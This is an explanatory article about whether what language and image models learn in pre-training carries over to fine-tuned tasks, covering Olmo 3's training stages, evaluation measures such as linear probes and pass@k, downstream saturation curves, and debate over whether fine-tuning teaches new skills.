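# Does what a model learns in pre-training carry over to the tasks it is later trained for?

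## What does it mean for pre-trained knowledge to transfer, and how is it measured?

Transfer learning means training a model on one task and then reusing it for another. Developers build almost all large language models (neural networks that read and write text) this way. They first pre-train the network on a very broad collection of text, then train it further to answer questions, write code or follow instructions. What the network learned in pre-training transfers if it improves performance on a later task. Researchers call the pre-training task *upstream* and the later tasks *downstream*.

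Pre-training uses most of the computing power that goes into a model, so developers want every improvement there to carry over to the finished model. Improvements often do, but not always, and to tell whether one has, readers need to know which models a researcher compared and with what test, because two reasonable tests can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### The stages of training

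Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released its training data, copies of the model saved during training, and the final model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The figures that follow are for the smaller version.

Pre-training used 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the total is the model's token budget. At each position in the text the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and training nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label anything. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the goal as maximising the summed log-probability of each token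 $x_t$ given the tokens before it. Flip the sign and take the average, and you have the loss, the number that training pushes down:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, which makes it easier to interpret. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

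The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. For Olmo 3 it climbed over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and then sank slowly to a tenth of that. Developers save copies of the model as they go, and each copy is a checkpoint. Checkpoints are a cheap way to compare shorter with longer pre-training, as a single run yields dozens of models. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, distrust the shortcut. A copy from the middle of a run dates from a time when the learning rate was still high, and it may do worse downstream than a model that completed its whole schedule on the smaller budget. So they trained more than 100 models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, each with a full schedule. (The decay may not always be a virtue, though: the claim of *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) is in the title.)

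After the main run, Olmo 3 went through mid-training, which used the same loss on 100 billion more tokens of denser material: the best of the pre-training text plus maths and code problems, question-and-answer data and written-out reasoning. Continued pre-training is any extra round of next-token training after the main run, usually on text from one domain. Developers call it mid-training when they plan it as a bridge to the later stages. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on another open model of about the same size, defines mid-training as "capability-oriented continued pre-training". Mid-training made up less than 2% of Olmo 3's tokens and raised its average on a group of maths tests from 23.5 to 59.8. Training on a final 50 billion tokens, a third of them from long documents, taught the model to handle longer inputs but lowered the maths average to 54.4.

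Strictly, the base model is the network immediately after pre-training, but the term is used loosely. Olmo 3 Base, released by Ettinger and colleagues, has already gone through mid-training and training on long documents, so two published "base models" may differ by a stage that added 36 points on maths.

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 2.27 million examples, each a prompt with a full answer. Stronger reasoning models had written many of the answers. The model learned to imitate these answers using the same next-token loss as before, now computed only on the answer tokens.

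Olmo 3 then went through preference training on 200,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the older method, in which people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, the method used for Olmo 3, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The better answers came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the worse ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. By this point, further training to imitate the larger model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but it could still learn from the contrast between better and worse answers. Post-training that aims to make a model follow instructions and behave as its developers intend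 is called alignment training.

The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL) on about 105,000 prompts. The model writes its own answers, and a program grades them by comparing maths answers with a reference or running code against test cases. For open-ended chat, another language model grades the answers. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and the update makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups of attempts. This kind of RL therefore depends on the model's *coverage*, the probability it already gives to complete correct solutions.

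On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, the model's score rose from 57.6 after SFT to 62.7 after preference training and 64.6 after RL. On IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, its score fell from 77.9 after SFT to 75.9 after preference training, then rose to 88.2 after RL.

### Three gaps that look alike

A researcher who writes that pre-training or fine-tuning "helps" may have any of three comparisons in mind, and they come apart easily.

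One measure of transfer is the gap in performance between a pre-trained network and one trained from random weights on the downstream task alone. This gap shrinks as downstream data grows. In 2021 OpenAI built Codex, a model for writing Python, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported, with some surprise, that starting from a pre-trained GPT model sped up convergence but did not improve the final result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning dataset was too large for pre-training to matter. That seems right, since Codex trained on code for 100 billion tokens, as many as the whole mid-training stage of Olmo 3. *Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) recounts mixed results for image models. In some work, pre-trained features beat training from scratch by a wide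 margin, but in later work on object detection, networks that started from random weights did as well or better, given proper normalisation and longer training.

Another is the gap between a base model and its own fine-tuned version. Its size varies with the kind of test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares official base models with the level that the best post-trained models reach on similar computing power. On MMLU-Pro, mostly a test of knowledge, the base models were already close to that level; on hard maths and on instruction following they were far below it. (These are different models, not the same ones before and after, so the comparison shows what was attainable rather than what any one model gained.)

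The gain from fine-tuning is also easy to misread as a measure of transfer. Suppose fine-tuning raises an early checkpoint's score on a test from 20% to 60%, and a later checkpoint's from 40% to 62%. The later checkpoint ends up with the higher score, so the drop in gain from 40 points to 22 doesn't mean that the extra pre-training hurt the model.

The remaining gap is between a fine-tuned model's score on in-domain tasks, which resemble the fine-tuning data, and its score on out-of-domain tasks, which don't. Papers define "out-of-domain" differently. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned on one dataset and tested the same skill on another, for example training on one collection of news summaries and testing on a second. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on maths and counted code reasoning, logic puzzles, table problems and commonsense questions as out-of-domain. A model could plausibly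 pass the first, milder kind of test and fail the second, so a claim that it "generalises out of domain" means little unless the reader knows the datasets.

To find out whether better pre-training gives a better final model, a researcher takes two models that differ only in their pre-training, gives both the same later training, and compares the results. None of the three comparisons above quite does this. The full test takes a lot of compute, so many papers use measures that need less.

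### What each instrument measures, and what it misses

Few-shot prompting is the way to measure transfer that takes the least compute. The researcher puts a few solved examples before the question and lets the model continue the text, without changing any weights. Sun and Dredze tried zero, two, four and six examples and settled on four for their checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3. They preferred this to tracking the loss because scores on real tasks do not always follow it.

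A few-shot score, however, depends on the prompt as well as the model. When Sun and Dredze changed the layout of the questions for a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a bare input-and-output format gave the lowest results, and the training format or a plain instruction gave the highest. The developers of a 30-billion-parameter model therefore score each checkpoint under several protocols and keep the maximum as an estimate of the best it can do (*No Second Run*, 2026). Small models score at chance on many maths, code and multiple-choice tests, so Ettinger and colleagues measure them there in bits-per-byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes, which can keep improving while accuracy stays at chance. A model can also learn things in pre-training that don't raise its few-shot score and show up only after fine-tuning.

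A second method, common in work on images, is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen features. The features are the numbers in the network's last layer before its output. The researcher runs every example through the unchanged network, records those numbers, and trains only the classifier on them. A high score means that the features already contain the information the task needs, in an easily readable form. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so its score reflects how well the network can adapt to the task.

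Deng and colleagues applied both measures to the same checkpoints. They trained a small image network, ResNet-18, for 200 epochs (passes through the data) to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then transferred each copy saved during training to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (upstream) | MNIST, frozen features | MNIST, full fine-tuning |
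|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5 | 70.24% | 96.47% | 99.30% |
| Epoch 200 | 95.32% | 88.47% | 99.46% |

The network at epoch 200 is far better on the upstream score, eight points worse on the linear probe, and slightly better after full fine-tuning.

To find out why, Deng and colleagues split the features into components ordered by size (a singular value decomposition) and trained classifiers on the large and small components separately. With the network frozen, accuracy on the digits using only the large components fell from 88.24% at epoch 5 of pre-training to 58.74% at epoch 200, while accuracy using only the small ones rose from 55.45% to 71.28%. They interpret this as long training on photographs making the large components more specific to photographs and storing useful detail in the small ones. Full fine-tuning then raised the accuracy of the large components to about 99% in both networks,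 and the later checkpoint kept its advantage in the small ones.

The fine-tuning difference of 0.16 points amounts to 16 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, so on its own it would prove little. But the pattern held up in larger networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a much bigger photograph collection, and transferred to nine other datasets. Accuracy with frozen features tended to peak partway through pre-training, while fine-tuned accuracy mostly kept rising, though the very last checkpoint was not always the best. The more serious limit is that these networks were pre-trained on human labels. When Deng and colleagues repeated the test with MoCo-v2, a method that learns from images without labels, frozen features kept improving with more pre-training. Next-token prediction doesn't use human labels either, so the early peak may well not occur in language models. The warning that probes and fine-tuning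 runs measure different things still applies to them.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) shows that a linear probe on frozen features can outperform full fine-tuning when the test data differ a lot from the training data, because fine-tuning changes features that were already good. Fine-tuning usually does better when the test data resemble the training data, so which method shows more transfer depends on the test set.

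Full fine-tuning comes closest to what developers care about, but its score reflects both what the network kept from pre-training and what the fine-tuning data taught it, and it depends on the training settings. Sun and Dredze gave every checkpoint the same number of epochs for fairness, but noted that checkpoints from different stages may converge at different speeds, which would favour some of them. For the larger Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates at the SFT stage alone. A compromise is to give each checkpoint the same short round of SFT and then compare scores. *No Second Run* does this because the ranking by base scores did not hold after post-training. Predicting the post-training ranking without any fine-tuning is harder because a knowledgeable model may still adapt poorly, according to *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026).

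### Repeated sampling and pass@k

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Raising k, the number of attempts, helps most on hard problems. Chen and colleagues give three programming problems that Codex solves in a single attempt with probability 90%, 17% and 0.5%, an average of about 36%. With 100 attempts, Codex is almost certain to solve the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third, which raises the average to about 80%. On their full test of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

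In practice nobody knows $p$. One could draw exactly k answers per problem and see whether any is right, but that estimate is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and average the result over all problems. The denominator counts the ways of picking k answers out of the n. The numerator counts the ways of picking k answers that are all wrong. Their ratio is the share of all-wrong groups, and one minus that is the share of groups with at least one success.

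Take 5 correct answers out of 100. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 95/100, or 5%. For k = 10 it gives

$$1 - \frac{95 \cdot 94 \cdots 86}{100 \cdot 99 \cdots 91} \approx 1 - 0.584 = 0.416$$

which is about 42%. A model that is wrong 19 times out of 20 gets a passing answer in ten tries more than two times in five. Plugging the measured 5% into $1-(1-p)^{10}$ looks equivalent but gives 40%. Chen and colleagues prove that this shortcut is biased; it comes out too low on average, because the curve flattens as $p$ grows. At the other extreme, with k = 96 there are only 95 wrong answers to pick from, the numerator is zero (a convention that *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) spells out), and the estimate jumps to 100%. This is a reason to keep n well above k.

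Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. Chen and colleagues describe it as picking the best of k samples with an oracle that knows the tests. With their strongest version of Codex, the oracle found a working program among 100 samples for 77.5% of problems. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, as assigned by the model itself, solved 44.5%. Pass@k also rewards luck. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing scores 25% at k = 1 and 99% at k = 16, which is why *INFUSER* (2026) leaves such tests out of its pass@k curves. Even on open questions, a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right number by luck, so *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32.

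Scores also depend on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, where more varied answers help. Papers also use the label Pass@1 differently. The formula above gives the average success rate under sampling, but Qi and colleagues use Pass@1 for a single answer at temperature zero, with no randomness. After SFT, one of their 1-billion-parameter models scored 14.1% on maths with that single answer, 16.1% with a majority vote over 16 answers and 36.0% on Pass@16.

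A stricter variant, pass^k, is the chance that all k answers are correct. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) treats it as a measure of consistency. If 5 of 100 answers are correct, pass^k is only 0.2% at k = 2.

One value of k isn't enough to compare a model before and after a training stage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* draws 256 answers per problem and reports pass@k at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, because pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. If a stage raises pass@1 and lowers pass@256, the model is better for a user who asks once and worse for anyone who can check 256 answers and keep one that works.

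## Why do scores on later tasks level off while pre-training still improves?

Researchers can plot many pre-trained models' scores on a later task against their scores on the pre-training task. Two studies that did this found different shapes, and both results are probably correct. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, plotted 16 image networks and found something close to a straight line. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, plotted about 300 times as many models and found curves that flatten.

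### The straight line

Kornblith and colleagues trained all 16 networks on ImageNet, where their accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. They then tested each network on 12 other image datasets, including food, birds, cars, textures and scenes, both by training a linear classifier on its frozen features and by fine-tuning the whole network. They compared scores as log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$ for an accuracy of $p$, because a one-percentage-point gain is a small change at 50% but halves the errors at 98%. On that scale, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation with average downstream accuracy of 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 for fine-tuning, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

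Pre-training helped little on two of the datasets Kornblith and colleagues tested. On car models, their best network reached 92.7% when trained from scratch and 93.3% when it started from ImageNet weights. On aircraft types, it reached 88.8% and 89.0%. The correlation of 0.99 also depended on training every network in the same way. When they used checkpoints that other groups had published, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to a few training choices, such as label smoothing, which trains a network to give the right label slightly less than full probability. Together these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they changed frozen-feature accuracy by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. The effect was much smaller after full fine-tuning.

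### The curve

Abnar and colleagues mostly analysed existing results, from more than 4,800 experiments that other researchers had run for other purposes. The experiments covered three types of image network, with 2,974 Vision Transformers, 1,593 MLP-Mixers and 249 ResNets, ranging from ten million to ten billion parameters. The upstream task was to classify images from either JFT, which has 303 million images in 18,000 classes, or ImageNet21K, which has 14 million images in 21,000 classes. The images in the 25 downstream tasks included ordinary photographs, aerial pictures of land use and slides of bowel tissue. For most of the analysis, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 25 labelled images per class. They call this few-shot evaluation, but unlike few-shot prompting of a language model, it involves training.

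Models with the same upstream score often had very different downstream scores, so Abnar and colleagues fitted their curve to the upper edge of the points' convex hull. Every point on this edge is attainable, because answering each question with model A at probability $p$ and with model B otherwise gives upstream and downstream accuracies on the straight line between the two models. An average through all the points would depend on which kinds of model researchers trained most often. Fitting the hull also cut the error in predicting the best models' scores by a factor of about ten.

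The curve they fitted is

$$e_{DS} = k\,(e_{US})^{\alpha} + e_{IR}$$

Here $e_{US}$ is the upstream error (one minus accuracy) and $e_{DS}$ is the downstream error. The constant $k$ sets how strongly upstream error affects downstream error, and $\alpha$ sets how the curve bends. The irreducible error $e_{IR}$ is the downstream error that would remain if upstream error fell to zero.

An invented case with $k=1$, $\alpha=2$ and $e_{IR}=0.2$ shows the effect:

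| Upstream error | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream error | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The first cut of 0.2 in upstream error lowers downstream error by 0.16, and the next 0.2 lowers it by 0.08. Removing the last 0.1, which would be a major achievement upstream, lowers it by only 0.01. If $\alpha$ were 1, equal cuts in upstream error would lower downstream error by equal amounts until it reached 0.2. So $e_{IR}$ sets the ceiling on downstream scores, and an $\alpha$ above 1 makes them flatten as they approach it.

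Abnar and colleagues call the accuracy at the ceiling the saturation value, which is 80% in the example. Nobody has a model with zero upstream error, so the exact value has to be extrapolated. But within the range of models they studied, accuracy had already leveled off on several tasks, including the tissue slides and the land-use pictures. On others, such as the car dataset, the gains shrank gradually.

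To check that the flattening didn't just reflect which models were in the collection, they trained their own. They varied the share of JFT used from 2% to 100%, the model size from about 9 million to 324 million parameters, and the length of training from 7 to 21 epochs. For each downstream task, all these models fell on the same curve, whether they had reached their upstream score through more data, more parameters or longer training. Differences in architecture and other training settings moved models off the curve.

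Noisy labels do not fully explain the ceiling. If some images could reasonably belong to two classes, no classifier can get them all right, and accuracy will stop short of 100% whatever the pre-training. This minimum error, called the Bayes error, depends only on the downstream task. Abnar and colleagues argue that it cannot be the full explanation because $e_{IR}$ for the same downstream task changed substantially when they switched the upstream dataset or the number of labelled images per class. Part of the ceiling therefore comes from having few labelled images, as $e_{IR}$ usually fell when the classifier had more. However, the flattening also appeared when they changed the method and fine-tuned all the weights on 1,000 images per task.

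Abnar and colleagues suspect that Kornblith and colleagues saw a line because the range of upstream accuracy was too narrow. The invented curve makes this plausible. Between upstream errors of 28.4% and 19.2%, the range that Kornblith and colleagues covered, it departs from a straight line by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to see in 16 noisy data points.

### What the upper layers add

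The early layers of a deep network tend to pick up simple patterns that many kinds of image share, while late layers tend to pick up details specific to the training data. Abnar and colleagues trained few-shot classifiers separately on the features from each layer. On ImageNet, which resembles JFT, later layers gave better results. On the tissue slides, features from layer 5 or 6 gave better results than those from the last layer before the output. Features from before the end of the network also worked best on the land-use pictures.

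Abnar and colleagues conclude that a task saturates when the network lacks the fine-grained features that the task needs. Further pre-training mostly improves the upper layers, which don't help with these tasks. This fits the result of Deng and colleagues, whose frozen features became worse for handwritten digits as training on photographs went on. However, Abnar and colleagues' evidence is only that, for each task, the plot of accuracy against layer depth had nearly the same shape as the plot of downstream against upstream accuracy. They did not test whether adding the missing features removed the plateau.

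Abnar and colleagues changed how they trained the last layer, the *head*, which turns features into scores for the upstream classes and which researchers discard when they move a network to a new task. They adjusted weight decay, a standard training setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Following up an effect that Zhai and colleagues had noticed earlier, they raised it in the head and left it at 0.01 in the rest of the network. Past a certain point, upstream accuracy fell while accuracy on some downstream tasks continued to rise.

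Two measurements suggest why. As weight decay on the head rose, the head's weights shrank and those in the layers just below it grew. The margin, the gap between the score for the right class and the best score for a wrong one, fell at the head and rose in the layer beneath. Abnar and colleagues interpret this as information moving out of the head, which is discarded for the new task, and into layers that are kept. Lowering the head's learning rate had the same effect. The best setting also differed between downstream tasks, and was high for tasks whose scores tracked the upstream score and low for tasks where the information in the head was of little use. Tuning pre-training for one downstream task may therefore make the model worse at another.

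Language models normally keep their output head during fine-tuning, so this mechanism can't carry over unchanged. But Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar trade-off in models of up to 4 billion parameters. They pre-trained copies of each model with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest pre-training loss, but 0.3 gave the best average on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. With 20 tokens per parameter, values well above 0.1 were best on both measures, and in the 4-billion-parameter model 1.0 was best on both. So the conflict was clearest in the model with the longer pre-training. A developer who chooses settings by pre-training loss alone can lower that loss and still end up with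 a worse model after fine-tuning.

### The same question in language models

Abnar and colleagues left language models to future work. In EvoLM, Qi and colleagues ran the kind of controlled comparison the question needs. They pre-trained models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters, based on the design of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. The training data was educational web pages, and the token budget doubled at each step from 10 billion to 320 billion.

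To test how the pre-training budget affects later tasks, Qi and colleagues took 1-billion-parameter models pre-trained on 20 to 320 billion tokens and put each through the same later stages. They continued pre-training each model on 50 billion tokens, of which 42 billion were maths and 8 billion were again general text, and then applied SFT on 100,000 maths examples. They made a second version of each model by adding RL for eight epochs on another 100,000 examples. In EvoLM's other models, they varied the later stages one at a time.

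Qi and colleagues measured upstream performance as average accuracy on six tests of commonsense and school science. To answer correctly, the base model only has to give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong ones. The 1-billion-parameter model rose from roughly 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, then gained less than one point by 160 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for longer and levelled off by 320 billion. The gains faded at roughly 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, whereas the "Chinchilla" rule they started from recommends about 20 as the best use of a fixed amount of computing power.

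Scores on later tasks also levelled off. On maths problems, with a majority vote over 16 answers, the 1-billion-parameter model after SFT scored about 8% when pre-trained on 20 billion tokens, 14.1% on 80 billion, 14.2% on 160 billion and 16.1% on 320 billion. With RL added, it scored 21.4% on 80 billion, 22.5% on 160 billion and 25.0% on 320 billion. Qi and colleagues call the benefit beyond 80 billion tokens negligible, which seems a little strong for a 3.6-point gain after RL, though that gain took four times as many tokens. Some out-of-domain scores fell after 160 billion tokens. Sun and Dredze also saw few-shot scores level off in OLMo-1B, but their checkpoints came from a single run.

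Differences of a point or two between pre-training budgets deserve little weight in any of these studies. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, found that task scores often jump up and down during pre-training, both on whole tests and on individual questions. A flat stretch may therefore hide a small improvement, and a small drop may not reflect a real decline.

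EvoLM also gives a reason not to apply one result from image models to language models. In the controlled experiments of Abnar and colleagues, a model's upstream score predicted its downstream score almost completely. Qi and colleagues compared a model that completed a full training run of 40 billion tokens with a copy saved at the 40-billion mark of a longer run. The two models had almost the same upstream accuracy, at 49.4% and 49.1%. But after the same SFT, the complete model solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in a maths test within 16 attempts, while the saved copy solved 9.4%.

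Comparing the models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters shows which model's scores level off. The figures below are for maths problems and out-of-domain tasks, again with a majority vote over 16 answers, first after SFT and then after SFT plus RL.

| Model and pre-training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Maths | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 80 | 14.1% / 21.4% | 24.6% / 31.0% |
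| 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 20 | 13.2% / 20.0% | 23.4% / 29.6% |
| 1 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 160 | 14.2% / 22.5% | 25.6% / 31.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 40 | 26.4% / 34.8% | 26.0% / 33.2% |
| 1 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 320 | 16.1% / 25.0% | 24.8% / 29.9% |

Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the small model (1 billion parameters) uses about as much on 320 billion tokens as the large one does on 80 billion. With that equal compute, the small model is better on every score shown. At 80 billion tokens each, the two are about equal. Doubling the tokens to 160 billion barely helps the small model but doubles the large model's maths score after SFT, so there was still more to learn from the text when the small model stopped improving. Qi and colleagues conclude that extra size also helps out of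 domain, but in this comparison the gain is 0.4 points after SFT and 1.6 after RL, which is too small to rely on.

### Which explanation fits which plateau

The image and language results call for different explanations. In the image experiments by Abnar and colleagues, scores on some tasks leveled off even with networks of up to ten billion parameters. If a task needs features that the pre-training data never force a network to learn, a bigger network won't learn them either. In EvoLM, with the same data and number of tokens, the larger model scored above the level where the smaller one stopped improving. The smaller model was therefore limited at least partly by its size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, likewise attributes the large gap in factual knowledge between the model's two sizes to the larger one's extra parameters, which can retain more of what pre-training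 taught.

Another explanation, related to missing features, is the distance between the upstream and downstream tasks, and several lines of evidence support it. Abnar and colleagues found that the tasks closest to the upstream data were the slowest to saturate. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) tested networks on datasets not scraped from the web. On nearly all of them, a model's average score on the others helped predict its score even after accounting for ImageNet accuracy, so real-world tasks share something that ImageNet doesn't measure.

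When pre-training and the later task are very similar, scores may not level off at all. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models that were trained on records of games between people and then tested on puzzles that required finding the right sequence of moves. Across ten model sizes and a thousandfold range of pre-training compute, more pre-training at a given size kept raising puzzle scores, and models that were better before SFT stayed better after it. The longest runs used about 52 billion tokens, so scores might still level off with more pre-training. But the same split of a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens was also best for both the loss on held-out games and the puzzle score, whereas Han and colleagues found no such match for weight decay.

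Distance between datasets is harder to turn into a reliable predictor of performance. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) measured it by optimal transport, roughly the least effort needed to rearrange one dataset's features into the other's. Networks generally lost more accuracy on ImageNet when fine-tuned on more distant datasets. Distance did not consistently predict accuracy on other unfamiliar datasets, so it is a better guide to forgetting than to gains on the new task.

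Finally, scores may level off because they are already near the test's maximum. This can't explain the main plateaus, because the ceilings that Abnar and colleagues fitted moved when the upstream dataset changed, and a score of 14% in maths is far below the maximum. It may explain the plateau on EuroSAT, one of the real-world image datasets, where accuracy is already very high. It matters far more for the strongest current models, many of which score above 90% on tests that were hard two years ago.

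### What frontier developers report

OpenAI made the clearest claim for larger pre-training runs in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called the model its largest yet and a step forward in scaling up pre-training, adding that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." The announcement also compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its predecessor, and with o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering:

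| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real code) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o everywhere, and by the largest margin in factual recall and competition maths. On maths and code it was still far behind a model whose extra training had gone into reasoning. (GPT-4.5 also had new post-training methods, so the gain over GPT-4o isn't due to pre-training alone.)

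People close to the project disagreed about what this meant. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called GPT-4.5 proof that scaling could continue and, as The Decoder reported, considered its gains in line with what the company expected from ten times the compute. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had originally meant the model to be GPT-5, and that it never showed the hoped-for improvement across the board. Bob McGrew, a former research chief at the company, argued in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) that pre-training was no longer the best use of compute, because the reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems. Chen and McGrew could both be right, since pre-training can improve a model exactly as much as predicted and still be a worse use of compute than something else.

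Developers continued to scale up pre-training. In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributed the model's narrower world knowledge, compared with the leading closed models, to less total training compute, and announced plans to use more compute for pre-training. In April 2026, Meta instead emphasised efficiency with Muse Spark. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that better architecture, optimisation and data let it match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It described the model as the first step on a "scaling ladder", on which each generation validates the last before the company trains a bigger one. If a new model can match one from a year earlier with a tenth of the compute, compute is a poor horizontal axis for comparing models from different years. Even among models of one period, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language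 Model Capabilities* found that base models with more training compute sometimes scored lower than those with less.

OpenAI's next very large run led to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that it was the company's largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without separating their contributions. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA, against 94.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 61.2 against 60.9 on a broad index of tests. On a test of scientific work at the command line, it scored 64.6% against 22.4%. GPQA has almost no room left for improvement, so its scores alone would suggest a plateau.

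In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra came from a new pre-training run and how large the model was. Brockman declined to discuss internal details beyond the number of GPUs, and said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. So outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's gain came from pre-training, or plot a curve like that of Abnar and colleagues.

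This limits how far the small-model results generalise. In EvoLM, the plateau appeared when a small model of fixed size was pre-trained on more general text and then trained for maths, while the larger model escaped it. Frontier developers usually enlarge the model along with the data. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that benchmark accuracy follows a simple and predictable function of training compute. Such a function can still flatten, but the finding suggests that developers can predict a plateau.

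For small models, some outside evidence supports the plateau that Qi and colleagues found. Their 1- and 4-billion-parameter base models, each trained on 320 billion tokens, performed about as well on English language tasks as TinyLlama-1B and Qwen1.5-4B, which were trained on 2 and 3 trillion tokens. This is a loose comparison because the training data differed. Developers of small models also haven't treated 160 tokens per parameter as a stopping point. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on about 840 tokens per parameter.

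## Does fine-tuning teach new skills or bring out what pre-training left hidden?

A base model often fails a test that it passes after brief fine-tuning. The model may already have been able to do the task, and fine-tuning only showed it what kind of answer to give, or the fine-tuning examples may have taught it something new.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace it to a 2023 study in which Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a strong instruction follower with 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn nearly all of their "knowledge and capabilities" in pre-training, and that later training teaches them which style of answer to use with people. Other findings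 point the same way: changing less than 1% of a model's parameters can be enough to adapt it to a task, and sometimes a careful prompt works with no change to the weights.

Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, argue instead that post-training mainly fits models to the kinds of task that people will test them on. They point out that developers now use up to hundreds of billions of tokens for post-training, about as many as were used to pre-train GPT-3. When a hard new test appears, developers collect SFT data and build RL tasks that resemble it, and models often reach high scores within a year or so.

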